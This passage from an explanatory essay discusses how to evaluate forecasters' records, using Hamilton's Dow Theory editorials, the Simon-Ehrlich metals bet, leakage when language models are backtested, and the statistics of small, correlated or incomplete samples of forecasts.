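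The developer could fix this by estimating how likely each claim looked on the day of the recording. Betting markets would provide an estimate for many political claims. For a claim that a share will double within a year, he could count how often similar shares had done so. Where neither is possible, a difficulty rating like Arb's is a rougher substitute.

### Hamilton's editorials

William Peter Hamilton, an editor of the *Wall Street Journal*, published 255 editorials on the direction of the stock market between 1902 and 1929. A researcher can read all of them, so the sample doesn't depend on which ones people remember. Hamilton followed the Dow Theory, which he had developed from the ideas of the paper's founder, Charles Dow. According to the theory, share prices move in long upward and downward trends, and people can recognise a change of trend from recent movements in an industrial and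 a railway share index.

The economist Alfred Cowles tested Hamilton's advice in a December 1932 talk, published as Cowles (1933), *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* According to Novel Investor's summary, *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle*, Hamilton announced 90 changes in the market's outlook, of which 45 were right and 45 wrong. An investor who followed him from 1904 to 1929 would have earned 12 percent a year, while the shares in the Dow Jones index returned 15.5 percent. Over 26 years, one dollar grows to about $19 at 12 percent and $42 at 15.5 percent.

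The 45 hits in 90 are weak evidence against Hamilton by themselves, since a forecaster can be wrong about half the changes and still make money if he is right about the big ones. The gap in returns is more serious. But someone who followed Hamilton sold their shares when he was gloomy, and either kept the money in something safe or bet on a fall. They therefore took less risk than someone who held shares throughout, and investors normally accept a lower return for less risk.

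Brown, Goetzmann and Kumar (1998), in *The Dow Theory*, repeated the test with an allowance for risk. They used two standard measures:

Sharpe ratio = (R − R_f) / σ

alpha = R − [R_f + β(R_m − R_f)]

R is the portfolio's average return, R_f is the return on a nearly riskless investment such as Treasury bills, and σ is the portfolio's volatility, or how much its return varies. R_m is the market's return, and β measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. The Sharpe ratio is the return above R_f per unit of volatility. Alpha is the return beyond what a mix of shares and Treasury bills with the same β would have earned.

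Applied to Cowles's own figures, these measures might reverse his verdict. If Treasury bills returned 5 percent, Hamilton's extra return was 7 percent and the market's was 10.5 percent. His Sharpe ratio was then higher than the market's if his volatility was less than two thirds of the market's. If his β was 0.3, a matching mix of shares and bills would have earned 5 + 0.3 × 10.5 = 8.15 percent, and his alpha was 12 − 8.15 = 3.85 percent.

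Shalen, an economist at the Chicago Board of Trade, reports that Hamilton's portfolio had a higher Sharpe ratio and lower volatility than the market, and an alpha of 4.04 percent. Brown and colleagues concluded that Cowles's evidence supports the opposite of what he inferred from it.

Neither calculation is wrong. An investor willing to hold shares through every crash would have ended up with more money by ignoring Hamilton. But the lower return doesn't prove that Hamilton couldn't predict falls, and the later study is better evidence on that question. Shalen notes, however, that by Brown and colleagues' own account, the costs of buying and selling shares would have offset the extra return. So Hamilton probably had some forecasting skill, though his readers would have had trouble profiting from it.

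Brown and colleagues probably did not choose their measures to make Hamilton look better, even though Cowles had published Hamilton's poor returns decades earlier. Both measures were already standard in finance, and the idea behind them was not new. Dimand and Veloce (2010), in *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices*, point out that Robert Rhea, another follower of the Dow Theory, had published a similar objection to Cowles in 1933.

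LeCompte, in *Classic Research*, adds that Hamilton was right about the market's short-term direction about 60 percent of the time. This doesn't contradict Cowles's 45 out of 90, which counted only changes of outlook. The 60 percent also needs a baseline, because if the market rose in 60 percent of the periods, someone who always predicted a rise would have been right just as often. Hamilton doesn't seem to have done that, since he was right more often in falling markets than in rising ones.

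A complete archive also allowed Brown and colleagues to work out Hamilton's method. They searched for the price patterns that best predicted his calls, and found that he tended to turn gloomy after prices had fallen for some weeks and hopeful after they had risen. They then tested these patterns on the market after his death, from 1930 to 1997. The results varied by decade and were better in severe downturns.

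Cowles's test of 24 financial publications that forecast the market between January 1928 and June 1932 is a good example of using chance as a baseline for a group. To allow for luck, he created 24 imaginary records by choosing random actions at random intervals, then compared the best real record with the best imaginary one. According to The Irrelevant Investor, an investment blog, the most successful publication did no better than the luckiest imaginary record. As a group, the publications did 4 percentage points a year worse than the average imaginary record.

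That last figure partly reflects the period. In 1931 the publications made sixteen optimistic forecasts for every three pessimistic ones, and the market fell by 54 percent. A random record that is optimistic and pessimistic equally often will beat a habitual optimist in a crash and lose to him in a boom. A test of the publications' timing alone would need imaginary records with the same share of optimistic forecasts as the real ones. In a study published in 1944, Cowles did accept that one unnamed forecaster had been successful for too long for chance to explain it.

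### Rebuilding a baseline that nobody wrote down

Hamilton's rivals are easy to reconstruct because old share prices survive. For most old forecasts the work is harder.

A trend is the easiest baseline to rebuild, but the judge still has to choose how to extend it. The 1980 forecast of the world's population in 2000 was too high by about 0.25 billion. In the early 1970s the population was growing by about 2 percent, or 75 million people, a year. Extending the 2 percent from the 1975 figure of 4.1 billion gives 6.73 billion for 2000, which is 0.63 billion too high, so the forecasters have a skill of 1 − 0.25/0.63 = 0.60. Extending the 75 million instead gives 5.975 billion, only 0.125 billion too low, so their skill is 1 − 0.25/0.125 = −1.

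A grader who knows the outcome can pick whichever trend rule gives the verdict she prefers. To prevent this, she can use the rule that had worked better up to the date of the forecast. The yearly increase grew a great deal between 1950 and 1975, so the percentage rule had the better record, and the forecasters pass when judged against it.

The baseline must also use the figures that people had at the time. In 2002 the energy company Enron drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer contain the original numbers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe this as a known problem when testing trading strategies on old data. A trend line through the corrected earnings would make the analysts of 2000 look unskilled for missing something the company had hidden from them.

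Rebuilding what informed people expected is harder, because those still alive know what happened. In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) propose a method that could help, which they call retrodiction. Historians write down what they expect missing evidence to show and how confident they are, then check when the evidence appears. The British National Archives, for instance, holds back many government files for twenty years, so a historian can say now what she thinks is in them. Gill and colleagues also suggest tournaments in which organisers who have seen newly released documents describe the background to other historians and ask them to predict the contents.

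A researcher could use the same design to build a lay baseline. She could give people a page of facts known in 1978 and ask what share of Canadian women would have jobs in 1990. Hardly anyone today knows the figure, so hindsight would bias the answers only a little. But participants would know that women's employment rose in most rich countries, so they would probably do somewhat better than people in 1978. An expert who beat them would therefore deserve extra credit. The method would fail for famous events, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, because participants would already know the outcome.

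Gill and colleagues also want to test historians' published guesses about missing evidence. They warn that many are worded too loosely to grade and don't state how confident the historian was. Both problems are also common in old forecasts.

### Language models as readers from the past

AI researchers use "backtesting" or, confusingly, "retrodiction" to mean testing a language model as if the date were earlier. A model can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, so a historian of forecasting could use its answers as a baseline for experts' forecasts from that date. This works only if the outcomes don't leak into the model's answers, and Paleka and colleagues found that they often do.

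A model's stated training cut-off date is not reliable. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave its cut-off as October 2023 and responded that it had no information about later events. When the instructions gave its cut-off as November 2023, it correctly described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. Paleka and colleagues can't rule out a good guess, since newspapers in October had already discussed a possible visit. They advise using only events from at least a few months after the stated cut-off or, to be safe, after the model's release.

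Search engines also leak later information, even when results are limited by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limiting the results to January to September 2024. One result, supposedly from January, mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize that the group won in October. Even if the pages are old, their ranking can reflect what has since become important. A search for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 gave prominence to American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

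Even the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a model on a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If the model is told that the question has been settled, it can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published test set had been settled early in this way, and that at least 10 percent in another were trivial for the same reason. The remedy is to use only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. The same rule should apply to the experts' forecasts. A forecast with a 2040 deadline can already have come true but can't yet have failed, so including it would raise the hit rate.

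Writing new questions from old news is riskier still, because newspapers report what happened and rarely what didn't. One set asked whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in advance. Even weak programs answered more than 80 percent of the set's yes-or-no questions correctly by picking up on such clues.

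A small leak of answers into the baseline model can make an expert who beats the baseline appear to lose to it. Suppose her Brier score is 0.19 and the model would score 0.20 without the leak, which gives her a skill of 0.05. If the answers to a tenth of the questions leak and the model scores 0 on them, its overall score improves to 0.18 and her skill falls to −0.06.

The difficulty is greater for old archives, because today's models were trained on texts about what happened after 1964. Telling a model to pretend it is 1964 works no better than asking people to forget how a war ended, so a researcher would need a model trained only on texts from before that year. Later information is easier to keep out of the search, however, because a scanned newspaper has a fixed date and contents and can't mention a later prize. If she uses a plain search that counts words, as Paleka and colleagues suggest,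 the ranking won't reflect later events either.

Paleka and colleagues also warn that models may copy human forecasts. Many test questions come from forecasting websites, where people had been publishing probabilities for months or years. Copying is a serious flaw in a study of whether models can match people, but it matters less for a baseline, because an informed reader of the time could have looked up the same probabilities. However, if the model copies the expert being judged, the researcher will be comparing her with herself. The researcher therefore has to remove the expert's own articles, and those that quote her, from the material the model can search.

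## The years covered and the size of the record

People who agree on the forecasts, the grades and the baseline can still reach opposite verdicts if they start or end the record in different years. A well-known example is the bet on metal prices between the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon.

### Five metals, 1980 to 1990

Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968), expected a growing population to make raw materials scarce and therefore expensive. Simon expected people to respond to high prices by using less, finding new supplies, inventing substitutes and recycling, which would bring prices back down. He let Ehrlich pick the materials for their bet and any end date more than a year away.

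Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each metal in autumn 1980. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in autumn 1990, after allowing for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less. All five metals became cheaper. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, according to Reason's *Betting on Humanity's Future*, a review of Paul Sabin's history of the bet.

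Even the size of the fall varies between accounts. The Independent Institute gives 57 percent, while Human Progress' *Luck or Insight?* gives 36 percent. The smaller figure is probably right. Consumer prices rose by about 58 percent over the decade, so if the cheque was in 1990 dollars, it was worth about $364 in 1980 dollars, or 36 percent of the stake.

Some of the fall in prices had little to do with either man's theory. Tin lost 71 percent of its value. In *A pragmatic market perspective on the cornucopian and neo-Malthusian environmental debate*, Spohn and Fitzpatrick attribute this to the 1985 collapse of an international agreement that had used stockpiles to steady the price. Copper was unusually expensive when the bet began, partly because of strikes in Chile, according to the Independent Institute.

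### The same bet in other years

Spohn and Fitzpatrick also give the metals' price changes from 1980 to later dates. Averaging the five changes gives the result of the bet for each end date, in 1980 dollars:

| End of the bet | Average change in real price since 1980 | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | −38% | Ehrlich pays $376 |
| 2000 | −59% | Ehrlich pays $585 |
| 2008 | +17% | Simon pays $167 |

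Simon's loss in 2008 depends on one metal, chromium, which had more than doubled in price, largely because China was making so much stainless steel. The other four metals together were 6 or 7 percent cheaper than in 1980, so Simon would have won again without chromium.

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, changed the start date as well. For every year from 1900 to 1998, they imagined spending equal amounts on the five metals and checked the inflation-adjusted value ten years later. Ehrlich would have won 61 of the 99 bets (61.6 percent), with an average gain of 12.8 percent. He would also have won 59.5 percent of 25-year bets. The decade of the actual bet, 1980 to 1990, was among the 15 worst for him.

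Kiel and colleagues conclude that Simon was lucky and that nobody should use the bet as an argument against environmental regulation. Metal prices respond to recessions, cartels, political upheaval and speculation, so the prices of five metals over ten years are weak evidence about long-run scarcity. For the same reason, Ehrlich's 61 wins are weak evidence that the world is running out of metals.

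The 99 bets also provide much less information than 99 independent bets would, because their periods overlap. The bet from 1900 to 1910 and the one from 1901 to 1911 share nine of their ten years, so they usually have the same winner. The 108 years of data contain only ten complete decades that don't overlap. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) replayed the bet by calendar decade, separately for each metal, and found that each man would have won about half the time.

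One boom can have a large effect on the averages. In the first version of Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), the data ended in 2007 and Ehrlich's average gain was 10.5 percent. Including 2008 added one bet, from 1998 to 2008, and raised the average to 12.8 percent. If the other 98 bets stayed the same, the new one must have returned about 240 percent. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Betting Against Apocalyptic Thinking*, Sabin thinks Ehrlich's advantage in the replay is largely due to an earlier slump, the collapse of commodity prices after the First World War.

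### Simon's side

Human Progress, which is sympathetic to Simon, replayed the bet over ten-year periods with data up to 2019. When it divided metal prices by workers' hourly pay instead of adjusting them for consumer prices, Simon won about 54 percent of the bets. It also applied the contract's clause voiding the bet if the United States was at war on the payment date. This excluded 37 bets and raised Simon's share to 70 percent.

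Both changes favour Simon. Wages have risen much faster than consumer prices, so a metal whose real price stays the same becomes cheaper in hours of work. The contract used consumer prices, although the price in hours of work is a reasonable measure of how well off people are, and Simon wrote that raw materials would become cheaper relative to incomes as well as to other prices. Human Progress also counts the War on Terror as a war, which probably removes the bet that ended in 2008, the one most favourable to Ehrlich.

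Simon's defence was that ten years is a short time. In *The Art of Forecasting* (1994), he argued that economists can't forecast prices over short periods but can forecast long trends very reliably. He would bet on corn becoming cheaper within a year, though he thought his advantage "very slight". For raw materials over five years he offered odds of 51 to 49, and hinted that he might go higher.

If a theory implies only a small advantage over ten years, winning one ten-year bet is weak evidence for it. Suppose a reader thinks that metals have a 60 percent chance of getting cheaper over a decade if Simon is right, and a 30 percent chance if Ehrlich is right. A fall in prices is then twice as likely on Simon's view, so if she started out undecided, seeing prices fall should make her 67 percent confident that his view is the better one.

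Longer price series are more informative, and they support Simon on the main point. Our World in Data found that the real prices of the five metals are close to their 1900 levels, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. This contradicts Ehrlich's expectation of steeply rising prices. But it supports Simon's claim that every natural resource had become cheaper throughout American history only if we measure prices in hours of work. By that measure, Human Progress finds that the basket became 87 percent cheaper between 1900 and 2019.

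Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, adds that only copper and chromium cost more in 2024 than in 1980, after inflation. He also cites a price index of 42 commodities that has risen modestly since 1950, and concludes that the result of the bet depends on the materials chosen as well as the years.

Ehrlich and Simon never agreed on a second bet. Bet On It's *Truth Serum* recounts that in 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a list of new bets, on trends such as carbon dioxide levels and the amount of cropland per person. Simon refused them all, saying it was like predicting that Olympic athletes would do better and being asked to bet on the weather instead. Kirchner reports that Ehrlich and Schneider's indicators later gave mixed results, while the measures of human welfare that Simon preferred improved a good deal.

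### What 7 right out of 12 can prove

The bet is one result, and few archive studies of a single expert have more than a few dozen. Suppose a researcher finds 12 dated forecasts by an economist, and 7 of them came true. The hit rate of 58 percent describes those 12 forecasts exactly, but it is a poor guide to how often her forecasts come true in general, because someone tossing a coin for each answer would get 7 or more right 39 percent of the time.

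The margin-of-error formula for large samples is unreliable here, because it relies on the observed hit rate, which may be far from the true one. A better method is to consider every possible true rate h and keep those that could easily have produced 7 out of 12:

|7/12 − h| ≤ 1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/12)

If the true rate is 32 percent, the right-hand side is 0.264. Results up to 0.32 + 0.264 = 0.584 would then be unsurprising, and 7/12 is 0.583, so 32 percent only just stays in. At the other end, the highest rate that stays in is about 81 percent. The economist could therefore be wrong two times out of three or right four times out of five. Statisticians call this range the Wilson interval, and it narrows slowly as the record grows:

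| Record | Hit rate | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|
| 7 right out of 12 | 58% | 32% to 81% |
| 35 right out of 60 | 58% | 46% to 70% |
| 350 right out of 600 | 58% | 54% to 62% |

Only the last record is long enough to show that the economist does better than a coin flip on yes-or-no questions. Showing this for an expert with a hit rate of 60 percent takes about 100 forecasts.

The same calculation helps test claims that a forecaster has improved or declined. By the strict count, the State of AI Report got 48 percent of all its forecasts right but only 2 of the 10 it made in 2025. Two out of ten is compatible with a true rate from 6 to 51 percent, so the drop could easily be bad luck.

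### Ten forecasts that rest on one cause

These ranges assume that each forecast succeeds or fails independently of the others. Suppose an engineer in 1980 makes ten forecasts for 2000, on topics such as speech recognition and computer-designed drugs, and all ten need fast computers. There is a 60 percent chance that fast computers arrive in time. If they do, each forecast has a 90 percent chance of coming true, and if they don't, a 10 percent chance. Her expected hit rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58 percent, but she will usually get about nine right or about one, and hardly ever about six.

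To find out how many independent forecasts these ten are worth, a researcher needs the correlation ρ between any two of them, which is 0 if their results are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. Here it is

ρ = 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.1)² / (0.58 × 0.42) = 0.63

and the equivalent number of independent forecasts is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.63) = 1.5

Making more forecasts of the same kind adds little evidence. Even a thousand forecasts with a correlation of 0.63 would be equivalent to fewer than 1/0.63, or about 1.6, independent ones. Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 have some of this problem, since many assume that computing power would keep growing quickly.

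If fast computers did arrive, a researcher can still use the ten forecasts to answer the narrower question of how well the engineer foresaw what people would do with them. The shared cause is then known, so the remaining successes and failures are much closer to independent.

If ten economists all fail to forecast a recession, their failures are little more evidence about economists in general than one failure would be. The economists read the same statistics and one another's reports, and there was only one recession to foresee. The Wall Street Journal surveys that Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang studied contain about 350 inflation forecasts from some 50 economists, but there are only seven inflation figures to check them against. These data are enough to compare the economists with one another in those years, but too few to judge how well economists forecast inflation.

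The value of ρ is often unknown. The researcher can then group forecasts that share a cause or a date and report the number of groups beside the number of forecasts. To get a range for the hit rate, she can have a computer draw whole groups at random, with repeats allowed, until it has as many groups as she started with, and then calculate the hit rate. The computer repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95 percent of the results is her range. With only a handful of groups, even this range will usually be too narrow, so she should say that the record is short.

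### Forecasts that nobody can find or grade

Some forecasts in a sample can't be judged because the page is missing, no one recorded the outcome, or the wording is too vague. Suppose a researcher draws 100 forecasts, of which 50 came true, 30 failed and 20 can't be judged. If she leaves out the 20, the hit rate is 50/80, or 62.5 percent. That figure is right for the full sample only if the 20 came true as often as the others.

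She can avoid that assumption by calculating the two extremes, as with the Tauri Group's unchecked forecasts:

lowest possible hit rate = 50/100 = 50%

highest possible hit rate = (50 + 20)/100 = 70%

Counting all 20 undecided forecasts as wrong gives a hit rate of 50 percent for the 100 forecasts, and counting them all as right gives 70 percent. The true rate must lie between these figures, so the researcher should report "50 to 70 percent". If a simple baseline would have got 45 percent of the same forecasts right, the expert beat it whatever the missing verdicts are. If the baseline would have got 60 percent, the researcher can't tell which did better.

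The range from 50 to 70 percent does not account for sampling error. If the 100 forecasts are independent and drawn at random from a large archive, the true rate for the archive could be as low as 40 percent or as high as 78 percent. A larger sample would bring those figures closer to 50 and 70, but the 20-point gap would remain if a fifth of the forecasts still had no verdict.

The researcher can narrow the 50-to-70 percent range only by settling more of the cases. She can pick 10 of the 20 unsettled forecasts at random and spend much longer on them. If 3 turn out to be right and 7 wrong, the range for all 100 forecasts becomes 53 to 63 percent. Because she picked the 10 at random, she can also estimate that about 6 of the 20 came true. That gives a best guess of 56 percent, well below the 62.5 percent she got by leaving out all 20.

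For forecasts with probabilities, the range of possible Brier scores can be very wide, because a 90 percent forecast with no verdict could add either 0.01 or 0.81 to the total.

### Forecasts that are not yet due

Forecasts whose deadline lies in the future also have no final verdict. Grading them early distorts the hit rate, because a forecast that something will happen can succeed early but can't fail early. Suppose that at the end of 2020 someone forecast 100 different events, each to happen by the end of 2040. Forty of the events will happen, spread evenly over the twenty years from 2021 to 2040:

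| Graded at the end of | Came true | Failed | Hit rate if open forecasts are left out | Hit rate if open forecasts count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 2030 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 20% |
| 2035 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 30% |
| 2040 | 40 | 60 | 40% | 40% |

If one in five forecasts that something will happen by 2040 has come true by 2030, an admirer who counts only the settled forecasts can report a perfect record, and a critic who counts them all can report that four out of five have not come true. Both figures are misleading. For forecasts that something will not happen by 2040, the bias runs the other way, since they can fail early but can't succeed early. Ray Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor has one forecast of each kind. Kurzweil could win on any day before the end of 2029 if a computer passed the Turing test, but Kapor can't win until then.

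A researcher who grades in 2026 should leave out every forecast with a deadline in 2027 or later, including those that have already come true. The same rule applies to questions that test language models on past events. Because it excludes recent long-range forecasts, so that one made in 2020 can be included only if it looked no more than six years ahead, she should report the hit rate separately for each horizon.

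A researcher who can't wait until 2040 can take the forecasts made at least five years ago and count how many came true within five years. This count is useful only alongside the number the forecaster expected by then, and it is not a hit rate. If a forecaster expected 25 of her 100 events to happen by the end of 2025 and 10 did, she was too optimistic about the first five years, though she may still be right about 2040.

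Forecasts with no deadline can come true but never fail. After losing the bet, Ehrlich compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says that things are going well as he passes the tenth floor. In the version quoted by Meadows, he added, "I still think the price of those metals will go up eventually". By 2008 the prices of three of the five had gone up. Simon's original challenge, that raw materials would not become more expensive "in the long run", had no end date either. The 1980 contract could produce a winner only because it set a date, and the date they chose happened to suit Simon.
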